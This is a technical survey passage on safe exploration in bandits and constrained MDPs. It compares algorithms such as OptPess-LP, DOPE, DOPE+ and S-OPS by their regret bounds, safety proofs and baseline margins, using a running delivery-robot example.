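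It is therefore enough that (α − 1)β ≥ (r − r0) · 2β/d. The radius cancels, leaving α ≥ 1 + 2(r − r0)/d. Since r − r0 is at most 1, Pacchiano and colleagues set α = 1 + 2/d, or about 7.7 for the robot. If the best safe policy is a mixture, the same argument applies with that policy in place of the best action.

The factor 1/d in the regret comes from the multiplier α. When the raised reward estimate of the chosen mixture is always at least the true reward of the best safe policy, the loss in each round is at most the gap between the mixture's raised and true rewards. This gap is at most (α + 1)β on average, where β is the confidence radius of the action drawn. The radii add up to order √(AK) over K rounds, so the regret is Õ(√(AK)/d). Halving the margin d therefore doubles the bound. Some dependence on d is unavoidable.

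*Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) later replaced 1/d with the more precise factor 1 + (1 − r0)/d, where r0 is the baseline's reward. With a margin d of 0.3, the factor is 3.3 if the baseline earns 0.3, but only 1.7 if it earns 0.8. A good baseline needs both a margin under the limit and a decent reward, and more of one can make up for less of the other.

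### Many related actions, and a baseline of unknown cost

If there are many actions, trying each one separately takes too long. OPLB, the more general algorithm in the 2020 paper, describes each action by p features and assumes that expected reward and cost are linear functions of them, so trying one action also gives information about similar actions. The available actions can change from round to round, as when a website recommends items to different visitors.

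OPLB uses the same rule with the same enlarged bonus, but its confidence radius depends on how well earlier trials cover the action's combination of features. The cost penalty applies only to the part of an action that differs in direction from the baseline, so the baseline has no penalty and stays available in every round. The regret is Õ(p√K/d), which doesn't depend on the number of actions. However, finding the best mixture can be computationally intractable. For separate actions, OPB is faster than OPLB, and its regret bound is a factor of √A better than OPLB's general bound.

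Both algorithms use the baseline's cost c0 to set the bonus. If the operator knows that the baseline is safe but not by how much, the agent can first run the baseline until it has estimated the margin d to within a factor of two. Pacchiano and colleagues showed that this takes between 8 log(1/δ)/d² and 32 log(1/δ)/d² rounds, with δ set to 1/K². For d = 0.3, that is between about 1,600 and 6,500 rounds in a run of K = 10,000 rounds, which can be more than half the run, and at most about 10,000 rounds when K is a million.

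In simulations with four actions, Pacchiano and colleagues lowered the cost limit step by step while the baseline's cost stayed at 0. Regret rose as the limit got closer to the baseline's cost, and OPB kept its expected cost within the limit.

### Limits on every chosen action

The limit of 0.5 in the robot example applies to the average cost over both the robot's random choice of route and the pedestrians it meets. If the true cost of the new route is 0.6, the robot eventually takes it on three trips in four, and each of those trips has an expected cost over the limit. A stricter constraint requires every action the agent takes to have an expected cost of at most τ.

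With separate actions, no algorithm can satisfy this constraint and still learn. As Pacchiano and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper, trying the baseline gives no information about the other actions, and trying another action may break the limit. The agent needs actions it can approach gradually. A doctor who doesn't know whether a full dose of a drug is safe can start with a small one. If side effects grow in proportion to the dose, the small dose also gives information about the full one. Reducing the dose replaces the coin toss, and every patient's expected side effects stay within the limit.

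Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, analysed this kind of problem and proposed the Safe-LUCB algorithm. One unknown vector determines both reward and cost, and the agent observes only the reward. An action of zero has zero cost, and the agent knows an upper bound on the vector's length, so it can work out a small region around zero in which every action is safe.

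In its first phase, Safe-LUCB draws random actions from the small safe region to estimate the unknown vector. In its second phase, it keeps a set of vectors that are compatible with the data, considers only actions that are safe for every vector in the set, and chooses the one with the highest optimistic reward. This is the optimistic-pessimistic rule without the enlarged bonus, so the first phase must be long enough to keep the agent from ruling out good actions for too long.

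How long the first phase must last depends on the slack at the best safe action, which Amani and colleagues call the safety gap. If the gap is positive, the agent needs to estimate costs with an error smaller than the gap. The number of exploratory rounds required grows only logarithmically with K and roughly with the inverse square of the gap. After that, the best action is always in the estimated safe set, and the regret is Õ(√K), as in a linear bandit without a limit.

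If the constraint binds at the optimum, the gap is zero and no finite number of exploratory rounds guarantees that the best action will be in the estimated safe set. After K′ exploratory rounds, the agent may have to stay about 1/√K′ short of the true limit. Leaving out constants, the total loss is then

K′ + K/√K′,

which is smallest, up to a constant factor, when K′ is about K^(2/3). Over a million rounds, 10,000 exploratory rounds give a loss of 10,000 + 10,000. With 1,000 exploratory rounds the second term rises to about 32,000, and with 100,000 the first term alone is 100,000. Amani and colleagues thus proved regret of Õ(K^(2/3)) for this case. The same bound applies if the agent doesn't know whether there is a gap.

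The better rate applies only when the limit doesn't change which action is best. Amani and colleagues assume linear rewards and a convex set of actions, meaning that any blend of two actions is also available. If the best safe action had slack and some unsafe action earned more, moving slightly towards the unsafe action would raise the reward without breaking the limit, so the first action couldn't have been the best safe one. When the gap is positive, then, no unsafe action earns more, and the limit only restricts how the agent may learn. Whenever the limit rules out the action the agent would otherwise prefer, the K^(2/3) bound applies.

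Amani and colleagues also proposed a variant, GSLUCB, that estimates the gap as it runs and stops exploring once the estimate allows it. In a simulation with a positive gap, GSLUCB did better than Safe-LUCB when neither was given the gap, but they gave no separate regret analysis for it.

Pacchiano and colleagues' 2024 paper also contains LC-LUCB, an algorithm that limits the cost of every action it chooses but avoids the K^(2/3) rate. Its regret is Õ((1 + (1 − r0)/d) · p√K) even when the constraint binds. It uses the enlarged bonus instead of the exploratory phase, and it requires every point on the line between an available action and the baseline to be available too. Unlike Safe-LUCB, it observes costs directly, and its √K rate carries over to Amani and colleagues' problem only in special cases.

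### The case for optimism about cost

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama argue in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (2022) that pessimism about cost is often the wrong choice. In their view, pessimistic algorithms need a known safe region of some size, which an operator may not have. They also argue that the regret of these algorithms grows like √K divided by the size of that region, even in problems where an agent that knew the limits would have regret of only order (log K)². The final version of the paper appeared in 2024 as *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes*.

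Like OptCMDP for CMDPs, the DOSLB algorithm lowers cost estimates instead of raising them. It treats an action as permissible if the action is safe under at least one set of constraints compatible with the data, then chooses the permissible action with the highest optimistic reward estimate. It requires a safe action to exist and the constraints to satisfy a mild technical condition at the optimum, but it doesn't need a baseline or a known margin.

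In return, DOSLB gives up anytime satisfaction. Its regret is of order (log K)², and its positive violation is Õ(√K). The regret counts only rounds that earn less than the best safe action, but its low value still depends on the violations. Once DOSLB has learned which constraints matter, it mostly chooses actions slightly beyond the true limit, and these earn at least as much as the best safe action.

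No algorithm can keep both regret and constraint violation well below √K in every problem, where K is the number of rounds. Chen and colleagues show this with a problem in which the agent chooses a number x between 0 and 1. The reward is x, the cost is ax, and the cost limit is 0.25. The unknown factor a is either 0.495 or 0.505, so the best safe choice is about 0.505 in the first case and 0.495 in the second. Telling the cases apart takes on the order of 10,000 noisy observations. If the agent chooses 0.5 in the meantime, it loses 0.005 in reward per round in the first case and exceeds the limit by 0.0025 per round in the second. Over 10,000 rounds, this adds up to a regret of 50 or a violation of 25. For longer runs, the two values of a can be closer together, so that the total always grows like √K.

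The √K term therefore appears in the lost reward of pessimistic algorithms and in the constraint violations of DOSLB. Which is better depends on how much harm it does to exceed the limit slightly. Chen and colleagues defend small violations with the example of a drug trial, where a drop in a patient's liver score slightly larger than the permitted one has almost the same effect. They add that the limit applies to an average, so some patients exceed it under any policy. This argument is convincing when engineers or doctors have set the limit with a safety margin. It fails when harm rises sharply past the limit, or when the operator has promised a regulator that every policy will meet it.

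Their simulation ran for 10,000 rounds on a two-dimensional problem with a cost limit of 0.5 and a best safe reward of 2 per round. Safe-LTS, a pessimistic algorithm by Moradipari and colleagues, never broke the limit but lost more than 7,000 in total reward, about a third of the best possible. Its average cost was about 0.2, less than half the limit. DOSLB had almost no regret but exceeded the limit by a total of about 800, or 0.08 per round. This excess is 16% of the limit, which some applications could not treat as negligible.

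The comparison probably overstates how much pessimism increases regret. In Pacchiano and colleagues' simulations, LC-LUCB had lower regret than Safe-LTS while also respecting the limit, so some of the extra regret may come from Safe-LTS itself. The theoretical advantage of (log K)² over √K also takes many rounds to appear. Leaving out constants, (log K)² is 85 and √K is 100 at 10,000 rounds, and they are 191 and 1,000 at a million.

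DOSLB is also slow, because the shape of the set of permissible actions makes it hard to optimise over. Even a simplified version has to solve (2p)^(m+1) optimisation problems per round for p features and m unknown constraints, which comes to 16 in the simulation and 160,000 with ten features and three constraints.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) removed most of this computational burden, for both hard and soft limits. Its algorithms use Thompson sampling, which adds random noise to the estimates instead of a calculated bonus. In each round they draw one random vector, add it to the reward estimate and subtract it from every cost estimate. A draw that raises the estimated reward in some direction therefore also lowers the estimated cost in that direction. With a constant probability, the best safe action then appears safe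 and has an estimated reward at least as high as its true reward. Finding the best action under the noisy estimates requires only linear constraints, apart from those that define the set of actions.

The noisy estimates can suggest an unsafe action. S-COLTS, the variant with a known safe action, moves the suggested action towards the safe one until its pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. With high probability, it never breaks the limit, and its regret is (1 + g/d) · Õ(√(p³K)), where g is the difference in reward between the best safe action and the known one. The same ratio appears in the derivation of the enlarged bonus. *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* (Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh, 2024) had used a similar two-step approach, but Gangrade and Saligrama note that its first step relies on a doubly optimistic method that is too slow to compute.

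Another variant, R-COLTS, needs no known safe action. It draws a number of noise vectors that grows like log K and uses the one that gives the highest estimated reward. Both its regret and its positive violation are Õ(√(p³K)). This is a factor of √p worse than the best doubly optimistic bounds that hold for all problems, but R-COLTS avoids the NP-hard problem that the earlier methods had to solve in each round. This makes soft limits practical for larger problems. A known safe action is still necessary when the violation has to be zero.

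*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) achieves zero violation when constraints change slowly from round to round, but it still assumes a known safe first action. It also assumes that every round offers some action with at least a fixed amount of slack.

Other work changes the goal. Das, Azize and Basu study how to identify the best safe policy with a given level of confidence in *Safely Optimal* (ICML 2026). They show that identifying it exactly is statistically unstable, which fits the example with the two values of a, where a tiny change in cost moves the best choice. *Safety by Design* (2026) considers realised cost instead of expected cost, for bandits with continuous actions. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses a variant of Pacchiano and colleagues' bandit problem with a known safe policy as a simpler case before introducing an algorithm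 that plans over many steps.

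## Planning over many steps when the dynamics are unknown

In a bandit problem, adding the confidence radius to each cost estimate is enough to keep the agent safe. This is not enough when the agent plans over several steps, because a policy's cost also depends on which states the agent reaches, and the agent has to estimate the transition probabilities too.

Suppose a caretaker sometimes locks the gate at the far end of the courtyard, so that the delivery robot comes out at a market instead of the square. The courtyard leg has an expected 0.2 hard stops, and the second leg has 0.1 from the square and 0.9 from the market. The robot knows these three numbers exactly but doesn't know how often the caretaker locks the gate. It met a locked gate on three of its first ten trips, so it expects 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.54 hard stops on the route, which is under the limit of 0.6. If the gate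 is actually locked half the time, the expected number is 0.70, which is over the limit. A penalty for uncertain costs would not help, because the robot knows the costs exactly and is uncertain only about the gate.

Earlier algorithms avoided the problem by assuming part of the dynamics. C-UCRL (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) learns rewards and costs but assumes the transition probabilities are known, as Liu and colleagues note. The bandit argument then still works, because higher costs at each step always add up to a higher total. C-UCRL satisfies its constraints with high probability throughout learning, but its regret over T steps is of order T^(3/4) instead of √T. AlwaysSafe (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) also learns the transitions. According to Bura and colleagues, it works only in environments whose safety-relevant features can be separated from the rest, and it tightens the constraint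 by a heuristic rule. It keeps violations at zero but has no regret bound.

### OptPess-LP

Liu and colleagues' OptPess-LP (2021) was the first algorithm to combine zero violation with √K regret when the transitions are unknown. It adds an extra penalty to the cost of each step to account for errors in the estimated transition probabilities. The estimated probability of each of the S possible next states may be off by up to the confidence radius β, and the cost of the rest of the episode is at most H from any of them. Errors in the transition probabilities at one step can therefore make the estimated cost too low by at most SHβ.

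Before each episode k, the agent goes through these steps:

1. For every state, action and step, compute the average reward, the average cost, the observed frequency P̂ of each next state, and the radius β.
2. Raise each cost estimate by (1 + SH)β, where the 1 covers the error in the cost itself.
3. Raise each reward estimate by αβ, with α = (1 + SH)(1 + 4H/d).
4. Compute the baseline's pessimistic cost, which is its expected total of raised costs in a model with transition probabilities P̂. If this is (τ + c0)/2 or more, run the baseline.
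5. Otherwise, find the policy with the highest expected total of raised rewards among all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most τ, and run it.

The last step is the linear program for a known CMDP, with P̂ and the raised estimates in place of the true values.

Even in a tiny environment the penalties are large. For the original robot, with two places, two routes and two legs, the cost penalty is 5β per leg and the reward bonus is 105β. The footpath policy has a true cost of 0.2, so its pessimistic cost is about 0.2 + 10β if the observed averages are accurate. The robot may leave the baseline once this falls below 0.4, which requires β to fall below 0.02 and takes about 44,000 trips. In a run of 10,000 trips it would never try the courtyard. In a run of a million trips, where the logarithm in β is slightly larger, it would start trying the courtyard after about 56,000 trips.

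Even then, OptPess-LP starts slowly. It does not cap its cost estimates, so it gives an untried courtyard leg a raised cost of about 24 hard stops, though the true cost cannot exceed 1. The footpath policy leaves 0.2 of pessimistic slack, so the robot can take the courtyard on the second leg in fewer than 1% of trips. After 100 such visits, the share rises to about 7%.

### Why every policy is safe

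The safety proof compares a policy's pessimistic cost, written C⁺ₖ(π), with its true cost C(π). Let V(s′) be the true expected cost of the rest of the episode from the next state s′. An identity known as the value difference lemma gives

C⁺ₖ(π) − C(π) = E [ Σₕ (raised cost − true cost) + Σₕ Σₛ′ (P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)) · V(s′) ],

where the expectation runs over the paths that π takes in the estimated model. To see why it holds, imagine that the agent follows the estimated model up to step h and the true environment afterwards. Moving the switch one step later changes the expected cost by exactly the two terms for that step. Moving it from the start of the episode to the end turns C(π) into C⁺ₖ(π).

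Suppose now that every true cost and transition probability lies within β of its estimate. At each step:

- the raised cost exceeds the true cost by at least (1 + SH)β − β = SHβ;
- the transition term is at least −SHβ, because S probabilities are each off by at most β and V is at most H.

The two sum to at least zero, so C(π) ≤ C⁺ₖ(π). A policy from the linear program has C⁺ₖ(π) ≤ τ and is therefore safe. In the remaining episodes the agent runs the baseline, which is safe by assumption.

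The inequality holds for all policies at once, so the planner can choose a policy using the same data that produced the estimates without weakening the guarantee. As in the bandit problem, safety does not depend on the reward estimates, even with a bonus of 105β. Liu and colleagues also show that c0 can be any upper bound on the baseline's cost that is below τ.

### Where the regret comes from

Write π₀ for the baseline and R⁺ₖ(π) for the expected total of raised rewards in the estimated model. Liu and colleagues split the regret into three sums:

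- baseline loss: R(π*) − R(π₀), over the episodes that run the baseline;
- optimism gap: R(π*) − R⁺ₖ(πₖ), over all other episodes;
- estimation error: R⁺ₖ(πₖ) − R(πₖ), over the same other episodes.

The baseline loss depends on K₀, the number of episodes in which the agent runs the baseline. In each of these episodes the pessimistic cost is at least (τ + c0)/2 while the true cost is c0, so the overestimate is at least d/2 and the K₀ overestimates sum to at least K₀d/2. But every run of the baseline also shrinks the radii along its path, which limits the same sum to order H²√(S³AK₀), plus a lower-order term. Together these bounds imply that K₀ is at most of order H⁴S³A/d². For d above 1, the lower-order term dominates and the bound becomes H⁴S³A/d. Each baseline episode loses at most H in reward, so the total baseline loss grows with K only through logarithmic factors.

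In an ordinary problem the optimism gap would be zero or negative, because the best policy is always available and its estimated reward is at least its true reward. Here the raised costs may exclude π*. As in the bandit problem, the enlarged reward bonus compensates for this through a mixture that runs π* with some probability and the baseline otherwise. The waiting rule guarantees that such a mixture is allowed, since a baseline with pessimistic cost below (τ + c0)/2 leaves at least d/2 below the cost limit for a share of π*. The linear program doesn't search over mixtures that choose between whole policies at random, but the mixture's expected visits are a weighted average of those of the two policies, and some ordinary randomised policy has the same expected visits in the estimated model. The program therefore always finds a policy with a raised reward of at least R(π*).

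Both terms of the remaining estimation error concern the policy that the agent runs, so it collects data where accuracy matters. Transition estimates for places the agent never visits can stay wrong forever without adding regret. Along the visited paths, the radii add up to order H√(SAK) over K episodes. Multiplying this sum by α, which is of order H²S/d, gives the leading term of the regret, H³√(S³AK)/d.

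### DOPE lets the planner choose the model

Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP and found that it stayed with the baseline for long stretches, which they attributed to excessive pessimism about cost. Their own algorithm, DOPE, adds a second kind of optimism. It searches for a policy and transition probabilities P′ that together give the highest raised reward, instead of planning with the observed frequencies P̂. P′ can be any model compatible with the data, as in OptCMDP, and the policy's total raised cost under P′ must be at most τ.

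This is still a linear program. Its variables are the expected numbers of times the agent takes action a in state s and moves to state s′, and linear constraints keep the implied transition probabilities inside their intervals. As with OptCMDP, the program has about S times as many variables as one that plans with P̂.

A planner that can pick a favourable model could assume that the caretaker hardly ever locks the gate, which would lower the planned cost of the courtyard. DOPE therefore penalises each step by H times the sum of the transition radii over all next states. In their proof, Bura and colleagues apply the value difference lemma to P and P′ and conclude that the penalty covers the difference in cost.

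One step in the published proof wrongly assumes that P and P′ are at most one radius apart. Each lies within one radius of P̂, so they can be two radii apart. The conclusion still holds. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting the midpoint H/2 from the remaining cost V does not change the transition term. The shifted V is at most H/2 in absolute value, which cancels the factor of two.

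DOPE's regret bound is H³S√(AK)/d, better than OptPess-LP's by a factor of √S. The saving comes from the shape of the transition intervals. For a next state with observed frequency p after N visits, DOPE uses the radius

√(4p(1 − p)L/N) + 14L/(3N), with L = log(2SAHK/δ),

which is narrow when p is close to 0 or 1. Since the frequencies sum to 1, their square roots sum to at most √S, so the radii for all next states add up to order √(S/N). OptPess-LP allows the full β for each next state and gets a sum of order S/√N. A version of OptPess-LP with the narrower intervals might therefore save the same factor without choosing a model.

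The robot's next place is certain, so the main part of the transition radius vanishes. DOPE's program can accept the footpath policy once the policy's pessimistic cost falls to 0.6, which takes at most about 2,900 trips if the observed averages are accurate. OptPess-LP needs about 44,000 trips.

### A flaw in DOPE's penalty

DOPE runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes and then relies on the linear program having a solution in every later episode. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, point out that this requires a penalty that never grows, but DOPE's penalty can grow. Suppose the gate was open on the robot's first 1,000 visits and locked on the next. The observed frequency of the market rises from zero to about 0.001. With L = 15, its radius rises from 0.070 to 0.078, so a baseline that just met the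 pessimistic limit may no longer meet it.

The flaw affects the proof that the program stays solvable, and therefore the regret bound. The policies remain safe because any solution of the program still satisfies the true limit. An implementation could also return to the baseline whenever the program has no solution. OptPess-LP does much the same, since it rechecks the baseline before every episode.

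Yu and colleagues' repair replaces the sum of the radii by an upper bound that depends only on the number of visits,

ε = 2√(SL′/(N − 1)) + 14SL′/(3(N − 1)), with L′ = log(HSAK/δ),

for N of at least 2. This bound can only fall as visits accumulate, and the regret keeps the same order. But it gives up the benefit of nearly certain transitions. With the repaired penalty, which Yu and colleagues state as 2Hε, the robot would need about 59,000 trips before the program accepts the footpath policy, more than with OptPess-LP. In an environment with only two states, a factor of √S is too small to make up for larger constants.

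### DOPE+ and the law of total variance

OptPess-LP and DOPE assume that a wrong transition could cause an error of up to H at every step. Yu and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE+, uses the fact that errors that large cannot occur at every step of the same episode.

The harm from a slightly wrong transition probability depends on how much the remaining cost V differs between the possible next states, which we can measure by the variance of V over the next state. In an episode of H steps, this variance can be as large as order H² at a single step, so bounding each step separately gives a total of order H³. But the total cost of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most of order H². By the law of total variance, this variance is the sum of the expected variances that the individual steps contribute, so a large contribution at one step leaves less for the others. Yu and colleagues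 prove that the sum is at most 2H², which for 100 steps is 20,000 instead of a million.

The penalty depends on the square root of the variance, so this saves a factor of √H. The main part of the penalty falls from 2Hε to 8√H · ε, and the regret bound falls to H^2.5 · S√(AK)/d.

The constants matter here, because 8√H is smaller than 2H only for episodes of more than 16 steps. DOPE+ also adds two terms to the penalty. The first, 4S√(HA/K), does not shrink with visits. For the robot, it comes to 0.16 per leg in a run of 10,000 trips. The second falls like 1/N but contains the factor 10,000 · H²S² · (log(HSAK/δ))², which is about 57 million in a run of a million trips. Even after a million visits, the penalty would be about 57 hard stops on a leg that can have at most one, so with the constants from the proof the robot would never leave the footpath.

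### How the bounds compare

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and regret terms that do not grow with K. The last column gives the value of the baseline-phase formula for H = 10, S = 20, A = 5 and d = 1.

| Algorithm | Regret | Baseline phase, in episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/d | H⁴S³A/min(d, d²) | 400 million |
| DOPE | H³S√(AK)/d | H⁴S²A/d² | 20 million |
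| DOPE+ | H^2.5 · S√(AK)/d | H³S²A/d² | 2 million |
| Lower bound without a constraint | H^1.5 · √(SAK) | none | none |

The lower bound also applies to constrained problems, because an unconstrained problem is a constrained one in which every cost is zero. The upper bound for DOPE+ is larger by a factor of (H/d)√S, which is about 45 in the example. Yu and colleagues attribute the factor H/d to the constraint. If the baseline leaves a fixed fraction of H as slack, H/d is a constant, and the upper bound matches the lower bound in its dependence on H but still has an extra factor of √S.

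In the example, each regret bound becomes informative only once the run is longer than the baseline phase. Regret over K episodes cannot exceed HK, and DOPE+'s leading term is smaller than HK only when K exceeds H³S²A/d². The same calculation for DOPE and OptPess-LP also gives the lengths in the last column. In shorter runs, even an agent that never leaves the baseline satisfies the bound.

With the omitted terms included, the bounds become useful only after even more episodes. DOPE+'s full bound has a term of order H⁵S³A/d² that does not grow with K, and in the example the √K term exceeds it only after about 80 billion episodes. The table therefore shows how the guarantees scale, but it can't be used to predict which algorithm earns more reward in a run of realistic length.

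### Several objectives

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, October 2026) extends this work to agents with several kinds of reward, such as speed and energy use. The researchers look for safe policies that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. Their CSTRL algorithm takes a fixed weighting of the objectives. PF-CSTRL explores once without any weighting, using a reward for visiting states and actions with uncertain estimates. It can then compute a safe policy for any weighting without further trials.

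The two algorithms plan with lowered cost estimates, as OptCMDP does, and then check safety separately by computing the highest cost u that the planned policy could have under any model compatible with the data. If u is above the limit τ, they run the baseline with probability (u − τ)/(u − c0) and the planned policy otherwise. This is the mixing rule from the bandit problem, applied to whole policies. The robot would use a planned policy with u = 1.0 on half of its trips.

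Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the algorithms execute meets all constraints. This holds only if the coin toss counts as part of the policy, because the planned policy alone may exceed the limit. The bound they prove on how far CSTRL's returned policy falls short in reward contains the factor H²/d², whereas the constraint contributes a factor of H/d to the regret bounds of DOPE and DOPE+. With H = 10 and d = 1, these factors are 100 and 10.

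### What the safety proof assumes

All these algorithms need to observe the cost of every step, and the observed costs have to be the ones that matter. Random noise is harmless because it averages out, but systematic error remains. If the robot's sensor misses one hard stop in three, the agent will eventually bring the recorded average up to 0.6 when the true average is 0.9. More data make this worse, because the pessimistic penalty that offset the error early in training shrinks. A robot that records every hard stop but not the cyclists who swerve around it can also meet its limit and still be dangerous. Bura and colleagues caution that a policy is only as good as its training environment and can violate basic truths that human operators know.

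The proof also requires rewards, costs and transition probabilities to stay the same from episode to episode. Suppose the robot takes 90,000 courtyard legs during the holidays, with 0.2 hard stops per leg, and another 10,000 after term begins, with 0.6. Its average is then 0.24. In a run of a million trips, OptPess-LP's raised estimate would be about 0.31, roughly half the current rate. The interval is narrow because the agent has a lot of data, but most of the data come from the holidays. The same problem arises if pedestrians change their behaviour in response to the robot, or if the next state depends on something the agent does not record as part of the state.

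Assuming a finite number of states is less dangerous, as long as the designer takes it literally. Ten sensors with ten possible readings each give ten billion states, so the agent would hardly ever see the same state twice. Its radii would stay wide, and it would keep running the baseline, which is safe but useless for learning. The obvious remedy is to group similar states, but this introduces a risk. If a cell on the map contains both a quiet corner and a busy crossing, its average cost depends on which part the robot usually enters, and that changes with the policy. Data from a policy that keeps to the quiet corner are then a poor guide to the cost of one that uses the crossing, and the confidence intervals no longer guarantee safety. The proofs for OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+ all treat each state separately, and Bura and colleagues left methods that generalise between states to future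 work.

Finally, the safety guarantee requires the confidence intervals for all states, actions, steps and episodes to hold at once. Liu and colleagues prove that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, every episode in a training run is safe with probability at least 95%. If the intervals fail, the theorem limits neither the number of violations nor their size, so it does not guarantee that at most 5% of episodes are unsafe. If an operator trains 20 robots in independent runs, the probability that the guarantee fails for at least one of them could be as high as 64%.

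These figures are upper limits, and the true failure rate is probably much lower. The proof adds up the failure probabilities of all intervals as if no two could fail together, and half of the 5% covers events that matter only for regret. Designers have to check what δ means in each paper. DOPE's safety guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 5δ and DOPE+'s with probability at least 1 − 14δ, so setting δ = 0.05 guarantees safety with probability at least 75% for DOPE but only 30% for DOPE+.

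Reducing δ widens the confidence radius only slightly, because δ enters the radius only through the square root of a logarithm. Making δ a thousand times smaller widens the robot's radius by about 18%, which it can offset with about 39% more visits. No choice of δ protects against a faulty sensor or a changed environment, because the probability statement assumes accurate costs and fixed dynamics.

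## How the safety margin sets the price of zero violation

The regret bounds for OPB, OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+ all contain a factor of 1/d, so they become weak when the baseline only just meets the cost limit. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows how much of this dependence is unavoidable. Over a long run, an agent can replace most of it with a dependence on the Slater margin ρ, which may be much larger than d.

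### Why a tight baseline slows learning

Given the data so far, let u be the highest expected cost that a new policy could have, and let e = u − τ be the amount by which u exceeds the limit. The mixing rule from the bandit problem lets the agent run the new policy with probability d/(d + e). On average, the agent has to run the baseline e/d times for every run of the new policy.

Suppose the delivery robot makes one choice per trip under a limit of 0.5, and its footpath has an expected cost of 0.49, so d = 0.01. A route without data could cost up to 1, so e = 0.5. The robot may take such a route with probability 0.01/0.51, or about one trip in 51. With the margin of 0.3 from the earlier one-step example, it could do so on three trips in eight. Collecting 100 observations takes about 5,100 trips with the small margin and about 270 with the large one.

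A small d does not mean that the environment itself is dangerous. If the safest route is a quiet lane that the operator has never tried, with an expected cost of 0.4, then ρ = 0.1. A robot that knew the lane's cost could use the lane as its baseline and take an untried route on one trip in six.

The margin d depends on what the operator knows, whereas ρ depends only on the environment and the limit. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) computes d from an upper bound on the baseline's cost. If tests show only that the footpath costs at most 0.49, the robot has to plan with d = 0.01 even if the true cost is 0.2.

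### S-OPS: plan first, then toss a coin

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) applies the mixing rule to problems with many steps and unknown transitions. Its algorithm, S-OPS, also allows rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, as if an adversary chose them. For example, the value of a fast delivery may depend on orders that follow no pattern. Costs and transitions still have fixed probabilities. Regret compares the agent with the single safe policy that would have earned the most over the whole run.

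S-OPS works with losses, and one can read the loss of a step as one minus its reward. Before each episode it does the following:

1. Shift the planned visits away from actions with high estimated losses. Then find the closest plan that meets the limit under lowered cost estimates and some transition model compatible with the data.
2. Compute u for the planned policy from raised cost estimates. For every state and action, use the compatible model that makes a visit there most likely, and cap the total at H.
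3. If u is at most τ, run the planned policy. Otherwise, toss a weighted coin and run the baseline for the whole episode with probability

λ = (u − τ) / (u − c0),

and the planned policy with probability 1 − λ.

CSTRL uses the same rule, which with high probability keeps the episode's expected cost within the limit even if the planned policy is unsafe. If there are several constraints, S-OPS computes λ for each one that the planned policy might break and uses the largest.

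OptPess-LP kept the two-leg robot on its baseline for about 44,000 trips. S-OPS avoids this wait because it uses the known value of c0 directly. On the first trip, u is 2 and the margin is 0.4, so the robot already explores with probability 0.4/1.8, or about 22%.

S-OPS divides each observed loss by the probability of visiting that state and action, instead of adding a bonus to the average past reward, which would be of little use here because past rewards need not resemble future ones. A loss of 0.5 at a step that the agent had a 10% chance of reaching counts as 5, which makes up for the nine in ten episodes when the agent would not have observed the loss. S-OPS deliberately divides by slightly more than the true probability, so its loss estimates tend to be too low, which is another form of optimism about reward.

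Stradi and colleagues proved a regret bound of order √K/min(d, d²), which for small d is much worse than the 1/d of earlier algorithms. Zuo and Stradi showed that the algorithm is better than this bound suggests. Rearranging the formula for λ gives

λ = (1 − λ) · e/d.

The planned policy meets the limit under lowered costs, so its excess e under raised costs can only come from estimation error. The agent runs this policy with probability 1 − λ, and doing so collects data that reduce the error. Weighted by this probability, the errors add up to order √K over the run. The expected number of baseline episodes is therefore at most of order √K/d, and each loses at most H.

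The original proof summed the errors without these weights and then allowed for the lowest possible probability of exploring, about d/H. This counted the small margin twice. The corrected leading term is H³S√(AK)/d, the same as for DOPE, although DOPE assumes that rewards have a fixed distribution.

### MA-OPS: find a better baseline first

S-OPS keeps the baseline it is given, so a small d slows it down for the whole run. MA-OPS, which Zuo and Stradi published in October 2026, first looks for a policy with more slack and then runs S-OPS with that policy as the baseline. The search ignores rewards and repeats these steps:

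1. Find the policy with the most slack under lowered costs and any compatible transition model. Call this optimistic slack ρ⁺. With high probability it is at least ρ.
2. If 2d ≥ ρ⁺, stop and keep the original baseline.
3. Otherwise, compute the highest cost that the policy could have under any single compatible model. The limit minus this cost is the pessimistic slack ρ⁻, which is at most the policy's true slack.
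4. If 2ρ⁻ ≥ ρ⁺, stop and make this policy the new baseline.
5. If neither condition holds, mix the policy with the original baseline by the rule from S-OPS. Keep tossing the coin, once per episode, until the policy has run once, then update the estimates and start again.

Both stopping conditions ensure that the chosen baseline has a known margin of at least ρ/2, because ρ⁺ is at least ρ. The agent doesn't need to know ρ. Because it is optimistic about reward, it doesn't settle too early for a mediocre policy. Its pessimism about cost keeps it from relying on a policy that only looks safe.

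The table shows what happens as the robot learns about the quiet lane. It leaves out other routes and sets the observed averages equal to the true values.

| Cost estimate of the lane | Probability of taking the lane | Optimistic slack ρ⁺ | Pessimistic slack ρ⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 ± 0.3 | 5% | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.4 ± 0.15 | 17% | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 0.4 ± 0.1 | 100% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.4 ± 0.033 | search ends | 0.133 | 0.067 |

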